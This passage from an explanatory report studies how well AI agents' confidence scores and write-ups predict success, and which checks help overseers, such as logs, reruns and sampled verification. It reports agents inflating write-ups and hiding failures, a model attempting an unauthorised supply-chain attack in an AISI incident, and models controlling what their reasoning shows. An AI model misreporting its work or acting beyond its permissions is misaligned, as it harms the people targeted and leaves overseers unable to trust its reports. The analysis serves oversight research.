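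For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it. None of the differences was statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for them, which is that a tidy fix reassures the reviewer. For one task, the first estimate was 45%, with the concern that the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the fix, the reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the fix failed.

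*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a related pattern in agents that reflect on their work when their confidence is low. Reflection often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because confidence in successful runs was already near the maximum. But in some failed runs, the agent produced a plausible but wrong explanation that raised its confidence, for example from 0.5 to 0.9. A low-confidence flag would therefore be least likely to catch the most persuasive false explanations.

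Asking a reviewing agent to look for bugs can reduce overconfidence. One agent estimated an 85% chance that a small fix to a library catalogue was correct. Another, told to find faults, estimated 25% because it correctly noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field. But for GPT, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes about equally, so it helped no more than recalibration would.

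Asking different models didn't solve the problem either. Tan and colleagues found that different models tend to repeat different mistakes on general-knowledge questions. But before the coding work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed. Only 13% of these shared predictions were right, and most were too optimistic.

### Training an agent's confidence on the result

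Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, to state at every step its confidence that the current attempt would succeed. The agent carried out household tasks in a text game, and part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This reward favours honest estimates. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, it earns 0.84 on average by stating 0.2, but only 0.35 by stating 0.9.

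Four versions of the training reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this reduction came from learning that failure was common. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so an agent that always stated a 6% chance of success would have had almost no calibration error. The ranking improved less, and the AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

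Hathidara found that the agent had become better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second text game it did improve at telling attempts apart, but only in the opening steps. A score that mostly measures task difficulty would help a manager decide what to delegate, but it would be much less useful for judging a write-up. Epoch gave Sol and Fable 5 the same task, so a difficulty score would have been the same for an honest account as for an inflated one.

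A model's internal states may contain more information about the particular attempt. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded these states at the points where an agent had chosen an action, averaged them over the run, and trained a simple classifier to predict success. They tested it with three small coding models on three kinds of programming task. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for a score based on the probabilities of the agent's words. In eight of nine comparisons, it also outperformed the method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which uses changes in the agent's confidence over the run.

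Both kinds of training need many tasks with known outcomes. Mammen and colleagues had between 200 and 1,014 tasks of each kind, none longer than ten turns, and a program could check every result. Nobody has hundreds of finished research projects with agreed grades. Even with that data, a score for success would be only indirect evidence about the write-up. If misleading write-ups were linked to failure as loosely as unfaithful chains of thought were linked to wrong answers in FaithCoT-Bench, the formula from that case would turn an AUROC of 0.84 for predicting failure into 0.63 for detecting misleading write-ups.

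### Calling an action harmful, and taking it

A model can also describe its own actions inaccurately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. Agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

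In October, AISI published an investigation into why the model Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. If an overseer had asked such a model beforehand about attacking a stranger's software, it could have answered that this would be harmful and then launched the attack anyway.

The answer may have been honest, but it would still have wrongly reassured the overseer. When an agent is pursuing a goal in the middle of a task, the moral judgement it would give if asked directly may have little influence on its next command.

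A confidence score that comes from the same model's outputs can have the same weakness as its other answers. If the model is consistently wrong about something, the error will affect both the write-up and the score. A reviewing agent that sees only the write-up, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, can't take into account runs that the write-up omits. Training can also distort both the write-up and the score. If developers reward an agent whenever a grader believes that it succeeded, they will reward inflated claims, and also high confidence if graders take it as a sign of success. Hathidara's reward avoided this because the game recorded whether the task was done. For a research paper, the recorded outcome would be the grader's opinion, and confidence trained on it would predict whether the paper convinces people.

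A fault in an agent's report doesn't always affect its reviewer or appear in its transcript. The AI reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues repeatedly rejected papers by an agent running the same model, and Fable 5 admitted in its transcript what it played down in its write-up. But an overseer can't assume that this will continue, since newer models can better control what appears in their reasoning.

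### Logs, reruns and checkable parts

Overseers do not need the model's opinion on any part of the work that leaves independent evidence. A command log records what the agent ran, even if the agent's reasoning and write-up leave it out. If the log contains 60 training runs and the write-up describes 40, the overseer knows to ask about the other 20. Checking the write-up's individual claims cannot reveal such omissions.

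Rerunning an experiment tests the result itself. In the example of the useless method, the best of ten runs looked 1.5 points better than average, but five fresh runs would average close to zero improvement. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made rerunning easier by supplying a single script that reproduced all of its paper's results.

Checking the work in parts also limits how much errors accumulate. Suppose the 50-step task is divided into five blocks of ten, with a reliable test after each block. A block succeeds 82% of the time, so an agent that repeats any failed block will need about 61 steps on average to finish correctly. If the only test comes at the end and the agent restarts after each failure, it will need about 137 steps on average.

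Dividing an agent's report into smaller parts can provide the set of similar cases that reliability estimates need. An agent may copy hundreds of figures from log files into tables. Because these figures are similar, staff can check a sample and estimate the error rate for the rest. If 3 of 60 figures are wrong, a random check of 20 will find at least one error 71% of the time. With enough checked figures, a hospital or laboratory could train a model to flag such errors and measure its AUROC as usual.

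But rerunning the code could not have fixed the problems that led to the two papers' rejection. The reviewers objected to hand-picked data, unconvincing experiments and conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and those faults would remain even if a script reproduced every number. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts who had spent months on the same question to judge the papers, and the reviews took days.
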